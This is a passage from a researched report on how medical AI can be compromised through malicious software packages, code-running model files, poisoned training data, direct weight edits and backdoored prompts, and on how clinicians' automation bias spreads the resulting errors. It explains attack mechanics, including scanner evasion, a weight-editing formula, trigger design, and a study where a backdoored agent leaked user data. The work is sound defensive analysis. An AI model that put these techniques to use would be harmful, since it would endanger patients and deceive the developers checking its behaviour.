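One of the two versions included a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program didn't use LiteLLM. The agents in the MONAI Label attack used the same general method. The malicious code in LiteLLM gathered cloud passwords, login keys and database credentials, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. As with XZ Utils, the attackers' mistake exposed the attack. A bug made each copy of Python start another until one engineer's computer ran out of memory and he looked for the cause. PyPI blocked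 the package the same day.

LiteLLM's developers said that customers who used its official packaged installation were safe because it specified exact versions of its components instead of fetching the newest ones. A medical manufacturer can do the same, but security fixes will then also be delayed until somebody approves them.

The published accounts of both attacks describe stolen credentials and no altered models. What else the attackers could have done depends on where each program sits:

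- Trivy often runs in the build system, where an intruder could replace the weights before the manufacturer signs the product. Stolen publishing credentials could also let the attacker release a false version later, as happened to LiteLLM.
- LiteLLM sits between a product and the outside language model. A malicious version could read every question about a patient and change the answer on its way back, for instance by deleting a finding from a draft radiology report. The weights would be untouched and the outside company's model would be working perfectly.

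Credential thieves have little reason to do either, since tampering would draw attention to the theft. But they can sell the access to someone with other aims. States also attack packages. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has linked several compromises of popular packages for JavaScript, a language common in web software, to a North Korean group.

### Model files that can run code

A model's weights are numbers, but for years the usual way to save a model in PyTorch relied on pickle, a Python format that can store almost anything a program has in memory. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what was saved, and Python carries them out in order when it opens the file.

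One permitted instruction is to call a named function with given inputs. Legitimate files need this to rebuild a table of numbers, for example. But the format doesn't limit which function a file can name, so a malicious file can name one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is loading, before anyone has given the model a scan. The rest of the file can then load a working model, and the user may notice nothing.

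Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only a short list of operations needed to rebuild weights. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but in April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed that an attacker could bypass it in those versions.

The larger MONAI toolkit, which is separate from MONAI Label and used to train medical imaging models, had similar flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Monai package*, part of a public database of software flaws, lists two from 2025. In the first, a function automatically treated any data whose name had a certain ending as pickle and opened it. In the second, the toolkit loaded model files safely in one place but used unsafe methods elsewhere, such as when opening checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

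Two other flaws in the toolkit resemble the one in MONAI Label. Before version 1.5.1, unpacking a malicious zip archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer, a flaw GitLab rates 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Before version 1.5.2, the code that downloads packaged models had a similar weakness, which GitLab rates 5.3. People reported both flaws to the developers, and no attack through them is publicly known. The flaws matter because people who fine-tune medical models routinely load other people's checkpoints and download packaged models.

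### Malicious files on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing AI models, and anyone can upload one, much as on PyPI. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the site that contained harmful code. When loaded, one of them connected to a remote computer and gave that computer's operator control of the user's machine. Some of the files were probably experiments by security researchers, but they still contained real harmful code.

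Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle instructions, but the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. Their creators had compressed the files in an unusual way and damaged the pickle data partway through, so the scanner could not read them properly. Python could not finish loading the files either, but it runs pickle instructions one at a time, so the malicious ones, which came before the damage, still ran. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report.

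Nobody knows how common such files are. By April 2025, Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, had flagged about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That figure mostly reflects how much of the site's content uses risky features rather than the number of attacks, since a harmless model in an old format can produce a warning.

Like the packages, these files gave an attacker control of the computer that opened them. At a medical manufacturer, that computer might hold patients' scans, radiologists' labels and the model in training. The attacker could then change the next product without altering the file that the manufacturer downloaded.

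A downloaded model can also come from the wrong person. Programs usually fetch a model by its author's name followed by the model's name. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in a demonstration that when an author deleted an account, somebody else could sometimes register the name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that still used the address would fetch the replacement. Developers can prevent this by requesting one exact revision of the model or keeping a private copy.

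### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face created the safetensors format so that opening a model file would not run code. A safetensors file begins with a short text index that lists the name, size, number type and position of each table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The file contains no instructions, so a program that opens it only has to copy numbers into memory. Outside auditors examined the format in 2023 and found no way to make it run code.

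The protection covers only the weights file. Some models also need Python code supplied by their author, and a user who agrees to run it is trusting the author as much as when loading a pickle file. Converting old pickle files also requires care, because it usually involves opening them. A cautious manufacturer would do this on an isolated computer that holds no patient data or passwords.

Safetensors also does nothing to show whether the numbers are the right ones. Consider the invented head-scan patients from earlier. Many models produce their final score by adding up evidence into a total *z* and converting it to a number between 0 and 1:

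*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

One of the weights, called the bias, is added to *z* for every patient. If an attacker lowers it by 1.1, the odds that the model gives to bleeding, *s*/(1 − *s*), fall to about a third of their original value for every patient. Patient A's score falls from 0.94 to 0.84, patient B's from 0.71 to 0.45 and patient C's from 0.58 to 0.31. At the usual threshold of 0.50, the product misses B and C, and sensitivity drops from 100% to 33%. This has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.75, but leaves the settings file unchanged.

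The altered file has the same size and index as the original and is still a valid safetensors file. It differs in one number out of perhaps a hundred million. A scanner for malicious code would correctly find none. The manufacturer could detect the change by comparing the file with a trusted copy, but only if the numbers were right when the supplier published them.

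## How altered data or weights produce selective errors

Lowering the bias of the head-scan model is a crude attack, because a manufacturer testing the altered model on a few hundred labeled scans would see its sensitivity collapse. An attacker who wanted the model to pass such a test would make it fail only on certain inputs. Researchers have done this by poisoning training data, editing weights, and tampering with add-ons and pretrained models that other developers adapt. The experiments described below all used research models, not products that hospitals rely on.

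### Backdoors, group errors and general degradation

Call the original model *f* and the altered one *g*. Let *x* be an ordinary input, such as a head scan, and let *x* + *t* be the same scan with a trigger *t*, the feature that activates the backdoor. A perfect backdoor meets two conditions:

*g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every ordinary input *x*

*g*(*x* + *t*) = *y*\*, the answer the attacker has chosen, such as "no bleed"

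A backdoor changes a model's answers on inputs that contain a trigger and, in practice, on a few ordinary inputs too. The trigger can be a small square in the corner of an image, a faint pattern of noise or an unusual phrase in a patient's notes.

A manufacturer's test set consists of ordinary inputs. If none of them carries the trigger, the altered model scores as well as the original, and adding more ordinary scans won't reveal the alteration.

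An error aimed at a patient group does not require a trigger. For example, the model might miss most bleeds in women over 80 but work normally for everyone else. General degradation makes the model worse for all patients. The table shows how each alteration would affect the results of a hypothetical test on 200 patients with bleeding, ten of whom belong to the targeted group.

| Version of the model | Bleeds caught in the test | Sensitivity in the test | In use |
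| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 180 of 200 | 90% | Misses 1 bleed in 10 |
| Backdoor | 180 of 200 | 90% | Misses every bleed on a scan with the trigger |
| Group error | 175 of 200 | 87.5% | Misses 6 bleeds in 10 in the targeted group |
| General degradation | 160 of 200 | 80% | Misses 2 bleeds in 10 |

With 200 patients, chance alone typically moves the measured sensitivity by about two percentage points, so 87.5% would not look alarming. The group error becomes obvious only if the manufacturer reports results for the ten patients separately, and even then ten is a small sample. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, describes compromised models as indistinguishable from sound ones under standard testing. That is accurate for a good backdoor but too pessimistic for a group error, because any representative test set includes patients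 from the affected group.

The backdoor is also harder to use because someone has to add the trigger to each targeted patient's scans, which requires access to the hospital's images as well as to the model. An attacker could avoid this by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the text that one type of scanner prints in the corner of its images. The backdoor would then affect many patients without further effort, but test scans from that type of scanner would reveal it.

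### Poisoned training data

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its total error over all the examples it sees. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds examples that carry the trigger and the wrong answer. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, a study of medical imaging models, write the quantity that training then minimizes as a sum of two parts:

(error on clean examples, compared with their true labels) + (error on triggered examples, compared with the attacker's label)

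The clean and poisoned training examples barely conflict, because the clean ones contain no triggers and the model learns nothing from them about how to respond to one. The model can learn to recognize the disease from the clean examples and the trigger from the poisoned ones, so its accuracy on ordinary scans need not suffer.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on how many poisoned examples this takes, which used general language models. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Bigger models got more text, as is usual, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500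 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured its effect by how much perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. Training on 250 backdoor documents produced a rise of more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked about equally well in a 600-million-weight model and the largest model, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the first and 0.00016% for the second.

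Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours. A half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often that backdoor worked. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

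#### Medical misinformation without a trigger

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues at New York University poisoned training data with false medical claims instead of a backdoor. They had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 fake research articles that contradicted accepted medical practice, at a cost of less than $100. They mixed the articles into The Pile, a public collection of text that includes much of the medical literature, and trained their own models on the result. These models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, although an article by NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, gives the impression that the team poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

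In the smallest effective attack, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate and increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to a passage of the study quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 4.8% is probably a rise in percentage points, because people judged the answers by reading hundreds of passages, and a sample of that size could hardly have shown a relative change of 4.8% to be significant. Over 7% of the poisoned model's answers were harmful, according to an Ars Technica article that Kowatek reposted as *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*.

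The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly consist of multiple-choice questions from across medicine, so a model that has learned false claims about vaccines can still correctly answer nearly all the questions it otherwise would. The harm appeared when the researchers asked the models to complete sentences about the targeted subjects. This is closer to a group error than to a backdoor, except that the errors depend on the topic instead of the patient. Anyone who asks about vaccines may get a harmful answer, and a test with enough questions about vaccines would show the problem.

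Poisoning during fine-tuning is equally hard to detect with benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested such poisoning on open and proprietary models, using real patient data and tasks in prevention, diagnosis and treatment. The poisoned samples changed the models' behaviour on these tasks without markedly lowering their benchmark scores.

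#### The proposed filter

Alber and colleagues also proposed a filter that checks a model's answers before anyone reads them. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into simple claims, each consisting of two medical terms and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".
2. A second program looks for the closest match in a database of 416,302 accepted medical relationships.
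3. If the database doesn't contain the claim, the filter flags the answer as possibly harmful. For a negative claim, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the result.

The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages, the figure usually cited from the study. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, and its accuracy was 78.1%. If all three figures come from the same set of passages, about seven in ten of those passages were harmful, and the filter wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Harmful answers would be much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 of every 1,000 answers were harmful, a filter with these error rates would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 560 harmless answers.

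The filter could help with a chatbot that answers general medical questions if someone reduced the false alarms. It could not protect the head-scan product, because a statement like "This patient has no bleed" does not contradict any general medical fact and can only be checked against the scan.

### Does the number of poisoned samples matter more than their share?

The finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model has spread quickly into writing about medical AI. Abtahi and colleagues state that attackers can compromise health care AI with 100 to 500 poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the training set. In their hypothetical example, an insider adds 250 images to a training set of a million, and the resulting radiology model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. This example goes well beyond what the 250-document experiments measured.

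Souly and colleagues measured the effect in language models, and only for backdoors with a trigger. They tested simple behaviours, namely writing gibberish, changing language and complying with a request, and left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more samples. The imaging study by Khan and colleagues doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned images matters for scans, because they poisoned a fixed 5% of the training images throughout and never varied the two separately.

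The New York University team assumed that an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. It estimated that an attack on a version of LLaMA 2 trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 fake articles, which is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text. This need not contradict the 250-document result, because clean data affects the two attacks differently. More clean text doesn't dilute a made-up trigger phrase, which appears nowhere else, but vaccines appear in a great many genuine documents, and each of those counteracts the fake articles.

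The same reasoning applies to diagnosis. Suppose an attacker changes the label on 250 head scans from "bleed" to "no bleed", and suppose the trained model gives each kind of scan a score equal to the share of such scans labeled "bleed". Real models are less tidy, but the comparison is still useful:

- **With a trigger.** The attacker puts the same mark on all 250 scans. Every marked scan in the training set says "no bleed", so the model gives marked scans a score near 0, whether the set holds ten thousand other scans or a million.
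- **Against a patient group.** The attacker picks 250 scans of women over 80 and adds no mark. If the training set has 400 scans of bleeding in such women, 150 still carry the right label. The score is about 0.38, below the threshold of 0.50, and the model misses the bleeds. If the set has 4,000 such scans, 3,750 are still right, the score is about 0.94, and the attack fails.

So the claim probably carries over to image backdoors, though none of these studies tested it on images at scale. It probably does not carry over to errors aimed at a patient group, because the attacker has to outweigh the correct examples from that group. The radiology case that Abtahi and colleagues describe is an error of this second kind. It would work with 250 images only if the training data contained few lung cancers from the targeted groups, which is true of groups that are rare in that data.

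The distinction between a fixed number and a fixed percentage of poisoned samples matters less for many diagnostic products, because their training sets are small. If a manufacturer has 50,000 scans, 250 poisoned scans make up 0.5% of them. One of several contributing hospitals could easily supply that many.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has a copy of the finished model can alter its weights directly, without touching the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical claims into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, all in one layer.

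Some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers *k* that represents a subject, such as insulin. It multiplies *k* by a table of weights *W* to get a second list, *v* = *Wk*, which represents what the model associates with the subject, such as treating high blood sugar. To swap in a false association *v*′, the attacker replaces *W* with

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ

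where *u* is another list of numbers, chosen so that *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. For insulin, the new table gives *Wk* + (*v*′ − *Wk*), which is exactly *v*′. For any other subject *q*, the result changes by (*v*′ − *Wk*) multiplied by *u*ᵀ*q*. The method chooses *u* to keep *u*ᵀ*q* close to zero for the subjects the layer usually handles, so the model's other knowledge stays nearly the same. Lowering the bias of the head-scan model had no such safeguard, which is why it affected every patient.

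Han and colleagues used 1,025 false statements to alter four open models with 6 to 8 billion weights, including Meditron, a version of Llama 2 adapted to medicine. In one example, an altered model gave the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen as 8,000 milligrams instead of 4,000. A dose that high can damage the liver. The false facts also appeared when the researchers rephrased the question or asked about a related subject. The models' perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general quality check would have missed the errors.

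The effect on exam questions was smaller. The researchers wrote a false statement about the subject of each of 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam and inserted these statements into Llama 3. The altered model gave a different answer to 36% of the questions.

These are small models from 2021 to 2024, and the researchers caution that the result may not extend to larger ones. Unlike a data poisoner, the attacker must be able to replace the weights file, but can choose each false fact individually and doesn't have to wait for anyone to train a model.

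### Compromised pretrained models and add-ons

A medical developer can adapt a foundation model by adding a small file instead of fine-tuning the model's weights. Khan and colleagues studied one kind of add-on, the learned prompt. The foundation models in their study compare an image with a short text description of each possible diagnosis and pick the closest match. A learned prompt is a list of numbers placed in front of each description, which a developer can tune with a few labeled images to improve the matching. Unlike a written prompt, it is meaningless to a human reader, and the file is easy to share.

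The researchers describe two ways for a backdoored prompt to reach a developer. A company that tunes prompts as a service could plant the backdoor, or an attacker could post the prompt on Hugging Face. In the experiments, they used 32 images per diagnosis to tune the prompt and the trigger together so that each reinforced the other. The trigger combined a small square in the bottom-left corner of the image with a noise pattern too faint to see, which changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. An attentive radiologist might notice the square.

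The researchers tested four medical foundation models on three sets of chest X-rays and three of tissue slides. The table gives five of the 12 combinations. "Attack success" is the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen diagnosis, excluding images where that diagnosis was correct. The last column shows the result after their proposed repair.

| Model and images | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, backdoored prompt | Attack success | Attack success after repair |
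| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC chest X-rays | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100% | 54.4% |
| PLIP, colorectal tissue | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| QuiltNet, digestive tissue | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% | 66.4% |

In most combinations, accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, as the definition of a backdoor requires. MedCLIP on MIMIC was an exception, with a drop of 11 points. A developer who knows how accurate a clean prompt should be could notice a drop that large, but someone who downloads a finished prompt may have nothing to compare it with.

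Several of these models are far from clinical quality. BioMedCLIP, with a clean prompt, classified only 35% of the MIMIC images correctly. The experiment shows that the method works on medical images, but a manufacturer that needed high accuracy would probably train with far more than 32 images per diagnosis and change more than the prompt.

#### From one model to another

A backdoored prompt can work on a foundation model that the attacker never used. Khan and colleagues moved prompts and triggers from one model to another without further tuning. The success rate of backdoors made on MedCLIP fell by less than 10 percentage points on BioMedCLIP, but those made on BioMedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, the result depended on the images. On digestive tissue, the backdoor remained almost as effective, but the prompt's accuracy on ordinary images fell substantially.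 A developer would probably reject such an inaccurate prompt, so a backdoor that transfers successfully isn't always a usable attack.

Adapters, a more common type of add-on, are small files of extra weights that change how a large model behaves. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, describe research in which a single backdoored adapter could infect many applications as users combined and shared it. They suggest that triggers in medicine could be symptom phrases, medical codes or patient demographics. Any of these might occur in genuine records, in which case the attacker would not need to add a trigger at the hospital. Their medical examples, such as a model that misreads cancer screenings for one group, are hypothetical.

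### Whether later clean training removes a backdoor

A backdoor can survive when a manufacturer fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so training never penalizes the model's response to it. The response weakens only if training happens to change the same weights for other reasons.

In the German-switching experiment, once the backdoor worked nearly every time, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. They compared only three mixtures, however, and found no clear rule. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. One study they cite found that gibberish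 backdoors survived such training. Another found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, although its authors had not planted them during the initial training.

The most direct test of a tampered pretrained model comes from outside medicine. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They planted a backdoor that made an agent send confidential user information to an outside server. They then fine-tuned the tampered models on clean examples, as an unsuspecting developer would, and report that the attack still worked. In a separate test, rewarding the agent during training for completing its tasks improved its performance but did not remove the backdoor.

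In the models they tampered with before the clean fine-tuning, Boisvert and colleagues made the backdoors unusually strong by poisoning a quarter or half of the earlier training examples. An outsider who slips documents into a public data set could not realistically poison such a large share, but a malicious supplier could, because it controls the whole training run. A medical developer should therefore expect a supplier's backdoor to be more durable than one from poisoned web pages.

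False medical knowledge can also survive fine-tuning. Alber and colleagues trained a poisoned model for ten rounds on 16,407 sound medical questions and answers, and harmful output did not fall significantly. Telling the model to follow the best medical evidence made no significant difference either, nor did giving it a relevant abstract from the medical literature. These tests were rough. For instance, the abstracts were tried with no more than 30 different prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement. The models also had no training in following instructions, so it is unsurprising that telling them to follow the best evidence failed.

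The repair in the table of imaging results trains a new prompt on clean images and, unlike ordinary clean training, also pushes it away from the suspect prompt. This nearly eliminated the MedCLIP backdoor on COVID-19 X-rays, but two-thirds of triggered digestive-tissue images still fooled QuiltNet. Developers can use the repair only if they already suspect the prompt.

The repaired prompt is new, and the attacker never altered the foundation model's weights. If the repair partly fails and the trigger still works on half or more of the images, the trigger is probably causing errors in the untampered model by itself, as any carefully designed noise can. The hospital would then have to both replace the tampered file and keep the attacker from altering its images.

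## How one bad update leads to many wrong diagnoses

A wrong answer from a medical AI harms a patient only if nobody corrects it in time. When the model misses a cancer on a mammogram, the radiologist or a second reader may still see it. Otherwise the cancer stays untreated until the next screening or the woman notices a lump. The number of patients a tampered update harms therefore depends on how many people read each scan and how much they rely on the AI.

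### An illustrative attack on breast screening

Suppose one vendor's AI reads 1,000,000 screening mammograms a year at 500 hospitals, and 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted screening has found cancer at roughly that rate in Sweden and Germany. The model catches 90% of the cancers until an attacker tampers with an update so that it catches only 45% of cancers in a targeted group that makes up 5% of the women. The attack and all the other figures are invented.

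The targeted group contains 50,000 women, of whom 300 have cancer. The original model misses 30 of these cancers and the tampered one misses 165. If clinicians catch half of the additional 135, about 68 women a year get an all-clear despite having a cancer that the original model would have flagged.

| Per year | All 500 hospitals | Average hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
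| Cancers | 6,000 | 12 |
| Cancers the original AI misses | 600 | 1.2 |
| Cancers the tampered AI misses | 735 | 1.47 |
| Extra cancers that clinicians miss too | 68 | 0.14 |

Overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 87.75%. The AI misses 0.27 more cancers a year at the average hospital, or about one more every four years. The hospital's yearly count varies by about one by chance, so its staff could not notice the difference. Across all 500 hospitals, the usual yearly total of 600 misses varies by only about 23 by chance, so 135 extra misses would stand out. But somebody would have to collect the results from every hospital, and many of the missed cancers would be found only a year or two later.

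Hospitals have overlooked much larger failures than this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. No one had tampered with it. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge its overall performance.

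### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The figure of 68 is based on the assumption that clinicians catch half of the AI's extra misses. They could catch fewer because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the example. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed, and on those the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. An eye tracker also recorded slightly fewer gaze pauses per second when the AI had missed the cancer, which suggests the readers searched less thoroughly.

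If clinicians caught 71% of the 135 extra misses in the example, 39 cancers would go undetected. If they caught only 39% of the misses, 82 would. Half is therefore a reasonable middle value for the share they catch, but the experiment is a rough guide. It was small, every reader did the round without AI first, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in practice. The 14 cancers were also ones that a working product had missed. A tampered model might miss cancers that are easier to see, and radiologists would probably catch more of those.

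Earlier experiments found larger effects. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also describes, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A tampered update would similarly reach clinicians after a long run of good advice.

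Warnings and explanations don't reliably stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says that in chest radiography, clinicians followed incorrect advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

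The AI may not have caused every error that matched its advice, since a case that is hard for the AI may be hard for people too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, which makes it possible to separate the AI's effect from the difficulty of the case. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and the other 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong. Over the whole trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI.

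The figure of 12 out of 120 understates the danger from tampering. Because 81 of the 120 diagnoses were wrong from the start, the pathologists were right without AI in at most 39. They abandoned a correct diagnosis in 12 of those, or at least three in ten. This rate is more relevant because an attacker's model would cause many errors in cases that clinicians normally get right.

Other recent experiments found weaker effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It did seem to pull people's answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*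 notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

Training physicians to use AI may help, but it isn't enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Forty-four of them worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, now an old model. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Most participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who received the flawed advice reasoned less accurately. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

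Some evidence suggests that clinicians trust a machine less than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a second reader reaching the correct decision were about twice as high after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. But this AI was as sensitive as the human readers and differed mainly in raising more false alarms, so the result may be weak evidence about cancers that an AI fails to mark.

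Clinicians who have relied on a product for years may be less alert than participants in such experiments, who have usually had little time to get used to the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna. In an editorial on the NHS experiment, she warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in performance after a software update.

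### Fewer human readings in the Swedish screening trial

In much of Europe, two radiologists traditionally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

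Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Doctors diagnosed 82 cancers between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

A gain of 6.7 percentage points on the 6,000 cancers in the example would mean about 400 more cancers found each year. The hypothetical attack would cause 68 to be missed. Giving up AI screening for fear of such an attack would therefore lead hospitals to miss more cancers than the attack would, although all of the attack's victims would be in the targeted group. An attack on a much larger group could outweigh the benefit of AI screening.

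The Swedish method also saves work. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 human readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group were each read by only one radiologist. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Most of the readings it saves are second readings, which would have caught some of the AI's errors. If tampering lowers a cancer's score from 10 to 5, the second radiologist never sees the mammogram, and the first may see no mark on it. As a rough estimate based on the NHS experiment, one radiologist would find 71% of such cancers without AI, but only 39% if the AI had failed to mark them. Two radiologists working independently without AI would find about 92%, since a cancer would go undetected only if both missed it (0.29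 × 0.29 ≈ 0.08). Of the 135 extra misses in the example, the two independent radiologists would leave 11 undetected, and the single radiologist using the compromised AI would leave 82. In practice the gap would be narrower, because radiologists tend to overlook the same difficult cancers.

Second readers are useful for head scans too. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 scans that two radiologists had read. The first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one of the AI products flagged, and the second radiologist found 16 of them.

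Even a legitimate update can change which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography AI. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. This update was an improvement, but if an update lowered the figure by the same amount, about 380 of the 6,000 women with cancer in the example would lose their second reader under the Swedish method.

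Some proposals reduce human reading further. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, calculated the effect of replacing one of the two radiologists with AI for every mammogram, and suggested that European rules might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk ones. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* estimated what would happen if nobody read the mammograms that an AI classified as clear. The AI ruled out 223 women who had cancer, 141 of whom radiologists had recalled for further tests. If hospitals used AI this way, no radiologist could catch any of the 135 extra misses in the example.

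### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

The mammography attack is hypothetical, but an accident in Britain gave a very large number of patients wrong results. QRISK2 is a calculator that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Family doctors use it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The software company TPP built it into SystmOne, its patient records program, which could fill in the calculator automatically from a patient's record.

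Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that SystmOne and QRISK2 used different codes for medical conditions, and that some of the translations between them were wrong. Other codes had been missing since before TPP added the calculator to its program. Geddes's *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, explains that doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got the right score. The online version also gave the right score, so the calculator's formula was not to blame.

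TPP found the errors in April 2016, and scores dating back to 2009 could have been wrong. It asked doctors to stop using the calculator, and the fix was ready by June 9. About 2,600 practices had to review roughly 100 patients each, or 260,000 to 270,000 people in total.

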